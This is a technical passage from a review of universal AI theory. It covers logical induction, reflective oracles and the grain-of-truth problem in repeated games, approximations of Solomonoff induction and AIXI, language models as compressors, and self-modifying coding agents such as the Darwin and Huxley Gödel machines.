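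*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists this assumption as one of the ways AIXI leaves out aspects of reasoning. AIXI weighs each program by what it outputs, however long it takes to run, whereas a physical agent has to guess the outputs of programs it lacks the computing resources to run. Mathematicians often make similar guesses. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, but they couldn't use deduction or Bayes' rule to work out how much more.

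### Gaifman's condition

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Every logically valid sentence gets probability 1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. For general statements he considered a further condition:

$$\mu(\forall x\,\varphi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\mu\big(\varphi(t_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi(t_n)\big)$$

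Here t₁, t₂ and so on list everything that can be named in the language. The condition means that the probability of a general law equals the probability that all its nameable instances are true.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) extended this work to a richer logic and asked when one can use such a probability to learn general laws from examples. They added a second condition, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, which requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one "separating" model. This is roughly a possible world in which any two different functions differ on something the language can name.

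Their example is the law that all ravens are black. The law implies that the first n ravens are black, so after n black ravens its probability is

$$\frac{\mu(\text{all black})}{\mu(\text{first } n \text{ black})}$$

Gaifman's condition makes the denominator fall toward the numerator, and Cournot's keeps the numerator above zero, so the ratio approaches 1. Suppose the law that all ravens are black starts with probability 0.01, and that otherwise each raven is independently black or not with equal chance. Observing ten black ravens then raises the law's probability to about 0.91. If the prior had treated every raven as a separate coin toss and given the law no weight, its probability would have stayed at zero however many black ravens were observed. Hutter and colleagues proved that a probability can confirm every general law with a separating model if and only if it meets both conditions.

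No program can compute such a probability. If a program never stops, then for each number n the axioms of arithmetic prove that it is still running after n steps. If the axioms have probability 1, so does each of these instances, and Gaifman's condition then gives probability 1 to "this program never stops". If the program does stop, the same statement gets probability 0. Computing these probabilities even roughly would therefore solve the halting problem. Hutter and colleagues called their own example of a reasoning agent "fictitious" because so many of its operations are incomputable, and left finding approximations as an open problem.

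Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that any computable approximation must give up part of the ideal, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the result in *New report* (2014). The proof concerns statements of two forms: "every number passes this check", such as Goldbach's conjecture, and "for every number there is another that passes this check", such as the twin prime conjecture, which claims that beyond any number there is another pair of primes two apart. Suppose a program's probabilities converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and approach 1 for every true statement of the first form. Then they converge to arbitrarily low values for some true statements of the second form.

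### Treating theorems as evidence

A more modest plan is to start with a computable prior and update it by Bayes' rule as theorems are proved. The problem, as *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains, is that a proof that A implies B tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. Learning this may lower someone's belief in the axiom.

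Suppose A and ten other statements each have probability 1/2, independently of one another. After proofs that A implies all ten, the probability of A falls to 1/1025, even though nobody has found anything wrong with A. Someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can therefore push its probability as low as they like, or raise it by revealing proofs that other statements imply it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat later found a prior and a way of updating it that resist this manipulation and converge to coherent probabilities. His work builds on an earlier prior of Demski's, which draws sentences at random and rejects any that contradict the ones already drawn.

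### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues asked what it would take to ensure that nobody with limited computing power could exploit a reasoner's probabilities, rather than what the right prior was.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the price P_n(φ), which lies between 0 and 1 dollar. A share is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly releases results. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

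A trader is a program that places orders each day. It must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the orders.

The continuity rule deals with self-reference. Gödel's method produces a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Without the rule, a trader could buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would stop it from trading. The rule requires the trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

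A trader's success depends on the value of its holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, consistently with the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

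Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover releases the sentence on day 20. The trader has risked at most 10 dollars and now gains 50 cents a day with no risk, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost 5 dollars. Once the theorem prover has released "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B.

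This criterion weakens the Dutch book argument enough that a limited reasoner can satisfy it. Someone who has already computed a distant digit of π could still beat the market on that digit, because the criterion concerns only traders that work quickly and go on winning forever.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any theorem prover, a program can produce such a market by simulating the traders and setting prices that leave them nothing to gain. The program has three parts.

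The first program gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If an order could push the trader's total losses above b dollars in some plausible world, the program scales the order down.

The second part combines all the traders into one firm. It goes through a list of every efficient trader, adds the k-th on day k with a copy for every whole-dollar budget b, and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^−(k+b). Together, the copies can lose at most 2 dollars. So if any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, because its share of those profits would eventually exceed the most the others could lose.

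The last part sets prices that limit the firm's profit. Suppose the price of whatever the firm buys is raised and the price of whatever it sells is lowered. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what costs a dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The program tries finite price lists until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to 2^−n dollars. The firm's total gain then always stays below 1 dollar, so no trader can exploit the market.

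For example, a market might have two traders, X with a weight of 2/3 and Y with a weight of 1/3. X values a sentence at 10 cents and orders 0.1 − p shares at price p, where a negative order is a sale. Y values it at 70 cents and orders 0.7 − p. Their weighted orders add up to 0.3 − p, which is zero at a price of 30 cents, the weighted average of the two valuations. The firm resembles Solomonoff's mixture, with traders in place of hypotheses and lost money in place of lost weight. However, a trader doesn't have to value every sentence and can specialize in exploiting one kind of pricing mistake, staying out of the market otherwise.

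### Pricing the digits of π

Let the n-th sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, and let the position of that digit grow so fast with n that no efficient trader can compute the digit by day n. If one in ten of these sentences is true, a share is worth 10 cents on average. Trader Y above buys 0.4 shares of each sentence at 30 cents a share, so it loses about 8 cents per sentence. Once its budget is gone, only X is left and the price is 10 cents.

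The general theorem requires the truths to look random, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the long-run share of true sentences differs from one in ten. Under that condition, a logical inductor's price for the n-th sentence on day n converges to 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out a dollar in a tenth of the cases, making 5 cents a share on average. It could limit its risk by waiting for earlier digits to be settled before selling more. When the theorem prover eventually settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence goes to $0 or $1. The theorem does not show that the digits of π meet the condition.

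### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence converges. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, making 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the axioms of probability, for similar reasons. Both results hold for any theorem prover, so revealing theorems in a misleading order can't make a price swing forever.

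A program's probabilities would converge even if it gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof and then switched to 1. A logical inductor does better because it can assign high probability to a provable sentence before a proof is found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms do not prove this in general. For each n, running the program on input n would prove that its output is one of the three. The probability the inductor gives that statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the run would take far longer than n days. The sum of its probabilities for the three possible outputs also approaches 1, long before anyone knows which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

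A logical inductor is also calibrated, in a qualified sense. Among the sentences to which it assigns a probability near 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. To see how it might not, suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, but after a cluster of a billion true sentences, the proportion of true sentences so far is far above 50%. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion repeatedly returns close to the assigned probability.

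Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly,

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

A logical inductor gives φ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, even if it currently considers φ unlikely. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding principle for proofs, that whatever the system will prove is true. The probabilistic principle avoids this obstacle because it is approximate. If a sentence is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on day n, that probability converges to 80% as n grows, and it comes so close that no efficient algorithm can predict which side of 80% it will fall on.

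For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction from its axioms has fewer than f(n) symbols. But the limiting probability it assigns to the unrestricted statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Everitt and colleagues write that the theory avoids the Gödelian obstacles for agents reasoning about improved versions of themselves. This is true of an agent's beliefs, but self-trust is not a proof that a successor will achieve the agent's goals, and the builder in the Löbian argument wanted such a proof.

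Finally, logical induction includes Solomonoff's theory of prediction. If one adds to the language new symbols that the axioms never mention, each can stand for one bit of an observed sequence. The limiting probability of any finite sequence x is then more than C·M(x), where M is the universal semimeasure and C is a constant, so the total log loss exceeds Solomonoff's by at most a constant. M does not dominate the limiting probabilities in the same way, because a logical inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together. If M did so when predicting the truth values of sentences one after another, a machine fed with coin flips would have a positive chance of printing a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic, which is impossible. The logical inductor's dominance over M holds only for the limit of its prices, and Putnam's argument still applies to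 any predictor that must answer by a given day.

### What logical induction lacks

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. It must find each day's prices by brute force, trying lists of prices for every sentence the firm might trade. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Its guarantees also don't apply to any particular day. One could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion doesn't depend on any finite number of days. In the theorems, prices becoming accurate "in a timely manner" means that from some point on, the price of the n-th sentence is accurate by day n, with no limit on when that point comes. The asymptotic guarantees for AIXI's successors have the same defect.

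Logical inductors also violate Gaifman's condition, as must any computable method whose probabilities converge to coherent limits. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a true general law that its axioms can't prove, however many cases it checks.

Having these probabilities doesn't settle how an agent should use them. The algorithm doesn't select which statements to work on, so it can't concentrate on those that matter for a decision. Everitt and colleagues hope it could support a decision theory for cases such as betting on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. One difficulty arises when an agent reasons about its own choice. Suppose its program will take action a. Then "the program takes action b" is false, and with enough time one can prove it false. In standard logic a false statement implies everything, so "if the program takes action b, it gets a million dollars" and "if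 the program takes action b, it gets nothing" are both true. People give sensible answers to questions about impossible cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well logical inductors handle such questions.

### Two AIXIs in one world

Reasoning about oneself is closely related to reasoning about one's equals. AIXI considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, because the second one's actions are not computable. Each agent's true environment is therefore missing from its mixture, and the proof that AIXI's predictions converge no longer applies to either agent.

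Game theorists had met a version of this problem earlier. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another, and come close to a Nash equilibrium, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

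It is hard to find beliefs that satisfy this condition for every player. Doing so requires a set of strategies that contains each player's best response when that player is uncertain which strategies in the set the others use. A set with a single equilibrium strategy for each player qualifies, but then nobody has anything to learn. The set of all computable strategies does not qualify, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is incomputable, like AIXI. Adding that response to the set changes the mixture, and the best response to the new mixture may again fall outside the set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts several impossibility results from the following years.

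### Reflective oracles

The solution came from reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where the program can toss coins and consult the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

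That last freedom prevents the usual contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed in that case.

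The same reasoning produces sensible play in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match and player B wins if they differ, and each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads. If A were more likely to show heads, B would always show tails, so A would always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that A is more likely to show tails also leads to a contradiction. The only consistent outcome is that both show heads with probability one half, which is the Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither player set out to randomize.

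An agent can also use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose two actions have values 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then equally good. The best response to a mixture of oracle-using strategies is therefore also an oracle-using strategy, so the set of strategies no longer needs to grow to include it.

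### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction in 2016 to give the first solution to the grain-of-truth problem for a large class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, now judge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where the convergence result required players who use Thompson sampling instead of ordinary Bayesian players.

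The 2025 paper fills the gap with a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the set, a best response to that prior. Bayesian players with such priors converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium when they know the game and repeat it forever. Players who know only that the game is computable also converge to one if they use Thompson sampling. These players need not assume that their opponents are rational. An opponent may be incompetent, cooperative or colluding with someone else, as long as its strategy is in the set.

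All the strategies involved are limit-computable, but this property is too weak to make them practical. The theory also departs from logical induction in the computing power it assumes. A reflective oracle would immediately reveal the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, since an agent can query it about a program that computes the digit. Reflective oracles let agents predict others as powerful as themselves by giving them all enormous computing power. Logical induction instead provides a way for a reasoner with limited computing power to form beliefs, but does not specify how it should act.

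The players must also share one oracle, which is a strong assumption. Suppose two people want to meet and can go to either the station or the park. Under one consistent oracle, both go to the station, and under another, both go to the park. If they consult different oracles, they can miss each other even though each has reasoned correctly from the answers received. The shared oracle coordinates their choices as a convention would, and the theory doesn't explain how agents would come to have one.

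### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts observations and rewards but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead describes agents that also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a universal prior over a class that includes all computable universes and has the grain-of-truth property, so these agents can form consistent predictions about one another.

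Once an agent predicts its own actions, those actions become evidence about other agents. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. It can't influence the other copy, so it should defect, which earns more points whatever the other copy does. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected score, given that it takes that action. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability q, the expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whenever q is above 5/7, which includes the case of exact copies, where q is 1.

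The new agents reason evidentially. The paper proves that, given a grain of truth, they converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Cooperation between similar agents can be such an equilibrium, whereas the only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect.

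The universal prior gives agents some reason to expect others like themselves. If an agent's program has 1,000 bits, describing a second, unrelated agent with a program of the same length takes about another 1,000 bits. Describing a copy of the first agent takes only an instruction to reuse its program. If that instruction has 10 bits, the copy's prior weight is about one thousandth of the combined weight of all unrelated programs, far more than a typical one of them has. The paper proves more generally that, under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

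This information may still be very limited. In the example, an agent that knew nothing else about the other player would be far from the 5/7 it needs to cooperate, and would have to learn from experience how similar they are. The equilibrium is also subjective, so an agent with mistaken beliefs about how others' choices depend on its own may never try the action that would correct them. The case for these agents also rests on evidential decision theory, which is less orthodox than causal decision theory, though the paper defends it as the rational standard for an agent that is part of its world.

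## Working systems that approximate the theory or replace proof with tests

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI as defined, and a Gödel machine may never find its first useful proof. Some people who build working systems therefore started from one of the formulas and replaced the parts that a computer can't evaluate. The builders of large language models didn't start from these formulas, but researchers later used the theory to describe the models. Other designers borrowed the Gödel machine's name and its goal of self-improvement, but replaced proof with testing. A theorem about the original design applies to a new system only if that system still meets the theorem's conditions, and few of these systems do.

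### An AIXI that runs on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts, the mixture over all programs and the search through all possible futures. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, was the first approximation of AIXI feasible to run.

The agent replaces the mixture over programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a 1995 method for predicting bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the most recent bits to use in predicting the next one. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two if it was a 0. There are 458,330 such trees that use at most the last five bits, and the number roughly squares with each further bit. CTW can still average over all of them quickly because the trees share calculations. At each possible branching point, it gives half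 the weight to stopping there and half to using one more bit. Trees that make fewer distinctions therefore get more weight, as short programs do in Solomonoff's prior.

Instead of doing the full search, the agent samples possible futures from its own model and concentrates on actions that did well in earlier samples. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, with four possible moves and 16 possible observations. Planning eight cycles ahead would involve about 280 trillion futures, even ignoring rewards, but the agent sampled 500 before each move.

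Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible score on the eight tasks where that score was known, and it did at least as well as two rival learning algorithms. The table gives the experience and search time it needed for near-optimal play on five of these tasks. The last two columns compare its average reward per cycle with that of a simpler planner, which sampled as many futures but did not build a search tree.

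| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per move | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger task, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. The agent can listen before it opens one, but listening reduces its reward. In the extended version it must listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door, so it has to plan several steps. The other tasks needed little planning. The hardest of the nine was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after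 eating a power pill.

The convergence proof still applies after these replacements, so the agent predicts well if some tree does. Veness and colleagues also argued, though not with complete rigour, that the agent is self-optimizing in environments where only a limited stretch of the past matters and no mistake is permanent. But they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound.

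The agent also explored by a heuristic instead of the calculation that leads AIXI to try an unfamiliar lever. It could plan only a few cycles ahead, too few to see the benefit of most experiments, so its designers made it act at random with a slowly falling probability. In tic-tac-toe, that probability was still about 61% after 500,000 cycles of learning.

In 2026, Kim and Lee combined the same context trees with AIQI, their agent that predicts its own future reward. The combined agent needs no tree search, and it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all their experiments when computing time was limited.

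### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Solomonoff's universal distribution M is incomputable, but one can easily sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on such samples.

The three hypotheses from the earlier worked example show why this could work. Their prior weights were in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1, so among 13 typical training sequences, 8 are all zeros, 4 are coin flips and 1 repeats 01. Eleven of the 13 begin with a 0, counting half of the coin flips, and 9 of those 11 continue with another 0. A network that minimizes its log loss must therefore predict a second 0 with probability 9/11, as the mixture does. It doesn't have to calculate the hypotheses' weights, because the training data already contain sequences from each hypothesis in the right proportions.

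With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the network's predictions would converge to the mixture's. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and the conclusion tautological. They had to stop each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They also proved that sampling some programs more often than others can still produce a universal distribution, which let them raise the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

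Larger networks predicted better. On data from random context trees, the largest Transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) matched the best possible predictor. On the programs' output, every network's loss was below the upper bound that the researchers had calculated for Solomonoff induction. The bound was loose, so this doesn't mean that the networks predicted as well as Solomonoff induction. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on unseen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, although the universal mixture has no such limit.

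A network that comes very close to the mixture on average can still do badly in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured closeness by η, the extra log loss in bits on data drawn from the mixture itself. If an environment has prior weight w, the exact mixture's total squared error there is at most proportional to log(1/w). For the approximation, the bound is proportional to

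$$\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

and Li and Teng proved that no better bound is possible in general, up to a constant factor.

Their proof modifies a good predictor so that it fails badly in a rare case but performs almost as well on average. They choose an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns a very low probability q, and replace the next N predictions after it with coin tosses. This increases the average loss by at most qN bits. If q is 2^−20 and the allowed increase is only 0.01 bits, N can be 10,485. In the environment that always starts with that stretch, the predictor guesses blindly 10,485 times in a row.

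The extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. This is a reason to add training data for important tasks that are rare in the original data. It also means that a good average score on a benchmark is weak evidence of good performance on rare tasks.

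By this result, a predictor that stayed within a finite η of the full universal mixture forever would have a finite total error in every computable environment. But Putnam showed that every computable predictor keeps making errors forever on some computable sequence, so no program can meet that condition. For real networks, the theorem applies only to sequences of limited length or to narrower mixtures.

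*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the same approach with a different source of synthetic data. Its network trained only on sequences from generic dynamical processes, so whatever it learned about natural language came from the text in its input.

### Language models as compressors

The developers of large language models trained networks to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by minimizing log loss. They did not derive the models from Solomonoff's theory. A method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress a text. The model's total log loss in bits is approximately the length of the compressed file, so better predictions make the file smaller. A symbol takes about 3 bits to store if the model gave it probability 1/8, and about 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2.

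The earlier bound on log loss means that the universal mixture can compress a text to at most the number of bits a language model needs, plus the length of a program for the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that length may be as large as 1.1 trillion bits. The bound holds for bad predictors as well as good ones, so it is not evidence that language models in particular resemble the mixture.

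In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. The model could evidently find patterns in material quite different from text.

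These figures leave out the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the files, but Solomonoff's theory counts the length of the program. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes. It saves 15.1 percentage points more than PNG, so it would have to compress more than 900 gigabytes of images before the model and its compressed files together took up less space than the PNG files.

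*The KoLMogorov Test*, a 2025 benchmark, made a more literal comparison by having language models write the shortest program they could to output a given sequence. The leading models of the time did poorly on both real and synthetic data. Smaller models trained for the task did better on synthetic sequences, but little of the gain carried over to real ones. At least for those models, predicting data well was a different skill from finding a short program for it.

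Researchers disagree about how far the comparison goes. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) say they have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that prediction approximates his method of induction. Based on the theory, they suggest that a prompt should include examples on which the model is least confident. In text classification, this worked better than choosing the examples on which it was most confident, especially for small models. The advice is useful, but one could also reach it by assuming that people and machines learn most from what they don't already know. A January 2026 paper states the opposite view in its title, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

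A more modest claim is that language models approximate Bayesian inference over some set of hypotheses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts this for controlled tasks, where small Transformers come close to the exact Bayesian answer. But the results don't extend to arbitrary prompts, and they don't imply that training is itself a Bayesian update of the network's weights.

Reordering the examples in a prompt tests whether a language model predicts as an exact Bayesian would. If the examples are independent, an exact Bayesian who knows this makes the same prediction whatever their order. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), language models fail this test, though they might still achieve nearly as low a log loss as a Bayesian.

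Order effects are evidence against the claim that language models treat a prompt's examples as interchangeable, but not against the claim that they resemble a universal predictor, because Solomonoff induction is also sensitive to order. Its universal mixture gives 500 zeros followed by 500 ones far more probability than a typical shuffled version, because the sorted sequence has a much shorter program.

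Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They also point out that ordinary training data contains the tasks people care about, because people wrote it, whereas random programs rarely produce anything similar. In practice, then, the training data largely determines which patterns a model favors, as the choice of universal machine does in the theory.

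### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a coding agent that modifies its own code and is then tested, instead of first proving that the change will help. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can change the scaffold but not the model.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to produce a child, which attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. A child that still functions can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because it may have better descendants.

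If an agent has score s, as a fraction of tasks solved, and c children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5. After four children, its weight falls to 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless agent that solves only 30%, so the search keeps returning to weaker agents it has hardly explored.

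On a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The system tests each child on a limited sample of tasks, with no proof or other guarantee that a change helps or that making it is better than waiting for a better one. Only the name and the aim of self-improvement connect the system to Schmidhuber's theory. It also can't rewrite its whole method of improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people wrote the step that turns failures into instructions, and that the agent can't edit it. The paper presents a successor that can edit this step.

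A rising score also doesn't show whether the agent understood its failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examines this using the system's public logs. The system usually picks the failed task at random, so if feedback on that task directs the edit, the child should solve it more often than the other tasks the parent failed. Across 145 modifications, the child solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, though the difference could easily be chance. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points, but it could have missed a small one.

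The edits may still have been useful, since an edit that fixed every failure equally often would show no advantage on the chosen task, and the system does prompt for general improvements. But the average edit achieved little. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks that parent and child had both attempted.

Rong He then simulated the search with edits that were sometimes good and sometimes bad, but had no effect on average. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, against 50% in the real run. Without an archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, the simulated score was 24% and the real one 23%. The simulation used measurements from the same runs, so it shows only that selection among undirected edits is enough to explain the rise.

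Feedback about a specific failure can help a model fix it. In a controlled experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing either the target failure or a different one from the same category. Seeing the target raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. For another small model, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. Fixing the target didn't reliably improve accuracy on new questions, except where many failures shared a cause that the model could find and repair.

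### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent that scores well may have poor descendants, so its score is an unreliable guide to whether it should produce the next child. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, the biological term for an individual and all its descendants. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing a clade's potential exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore calls the method an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. The proof gives the method a closer link to the theory than the Darwin version has, but in practice nobody knows a clade's potential, so the machine has to estimate it from test results.

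*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) describes the selection rule. For each agent, the machine counts the successes and failures in that agent's clade and draws a random number from a distribution based on those counts. The agent with the highest draw produces the next child. This is a form of Thompson sampling, and it favours agents whose clades have good records while still giving a chance to those whose clades have few attempts. A clade with 1 success in 2 attempts gets a higher draw than one with 30 in 50 about 36% of the time.

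The machine's designers reported a score of 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported 78.3% for a later system, also on 60 tasks. The two systems used different language models, so the scores don't establish which search method is better.

Darzi and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same models and the same number of tests for each method. On programming problems not used in the search, the Huxley-Gödel rule raised GPT-4o's score from 81.2% to 85.1%. On a harder set, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 57.4% to 64.0%. A simple formula that predicted the value of an edit before running it achieved 87.0% and 65.2% on the two sets. The formula's 1.9-point lead on the first set could be due to chance, but the comparison shows no special advantage for the rule inspired by the Gödel machine.

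Changing the scaffold also has limited benefits while the language model stays fixed. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the scaffold it used to play text-based games. Its progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in one game of moderate difficulty, but did not rise in the much harder NetHack. Zhou also cites evidence that scaffolds improved this way can overfit their test tasks and may do no better than the original agent given more attempts.

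### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep the rule that a change needs a justification, but accept statistical evidence instead of proof. Their method tests each candidate change, whatever its source, against the current version on fresh examples, and limits the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement.

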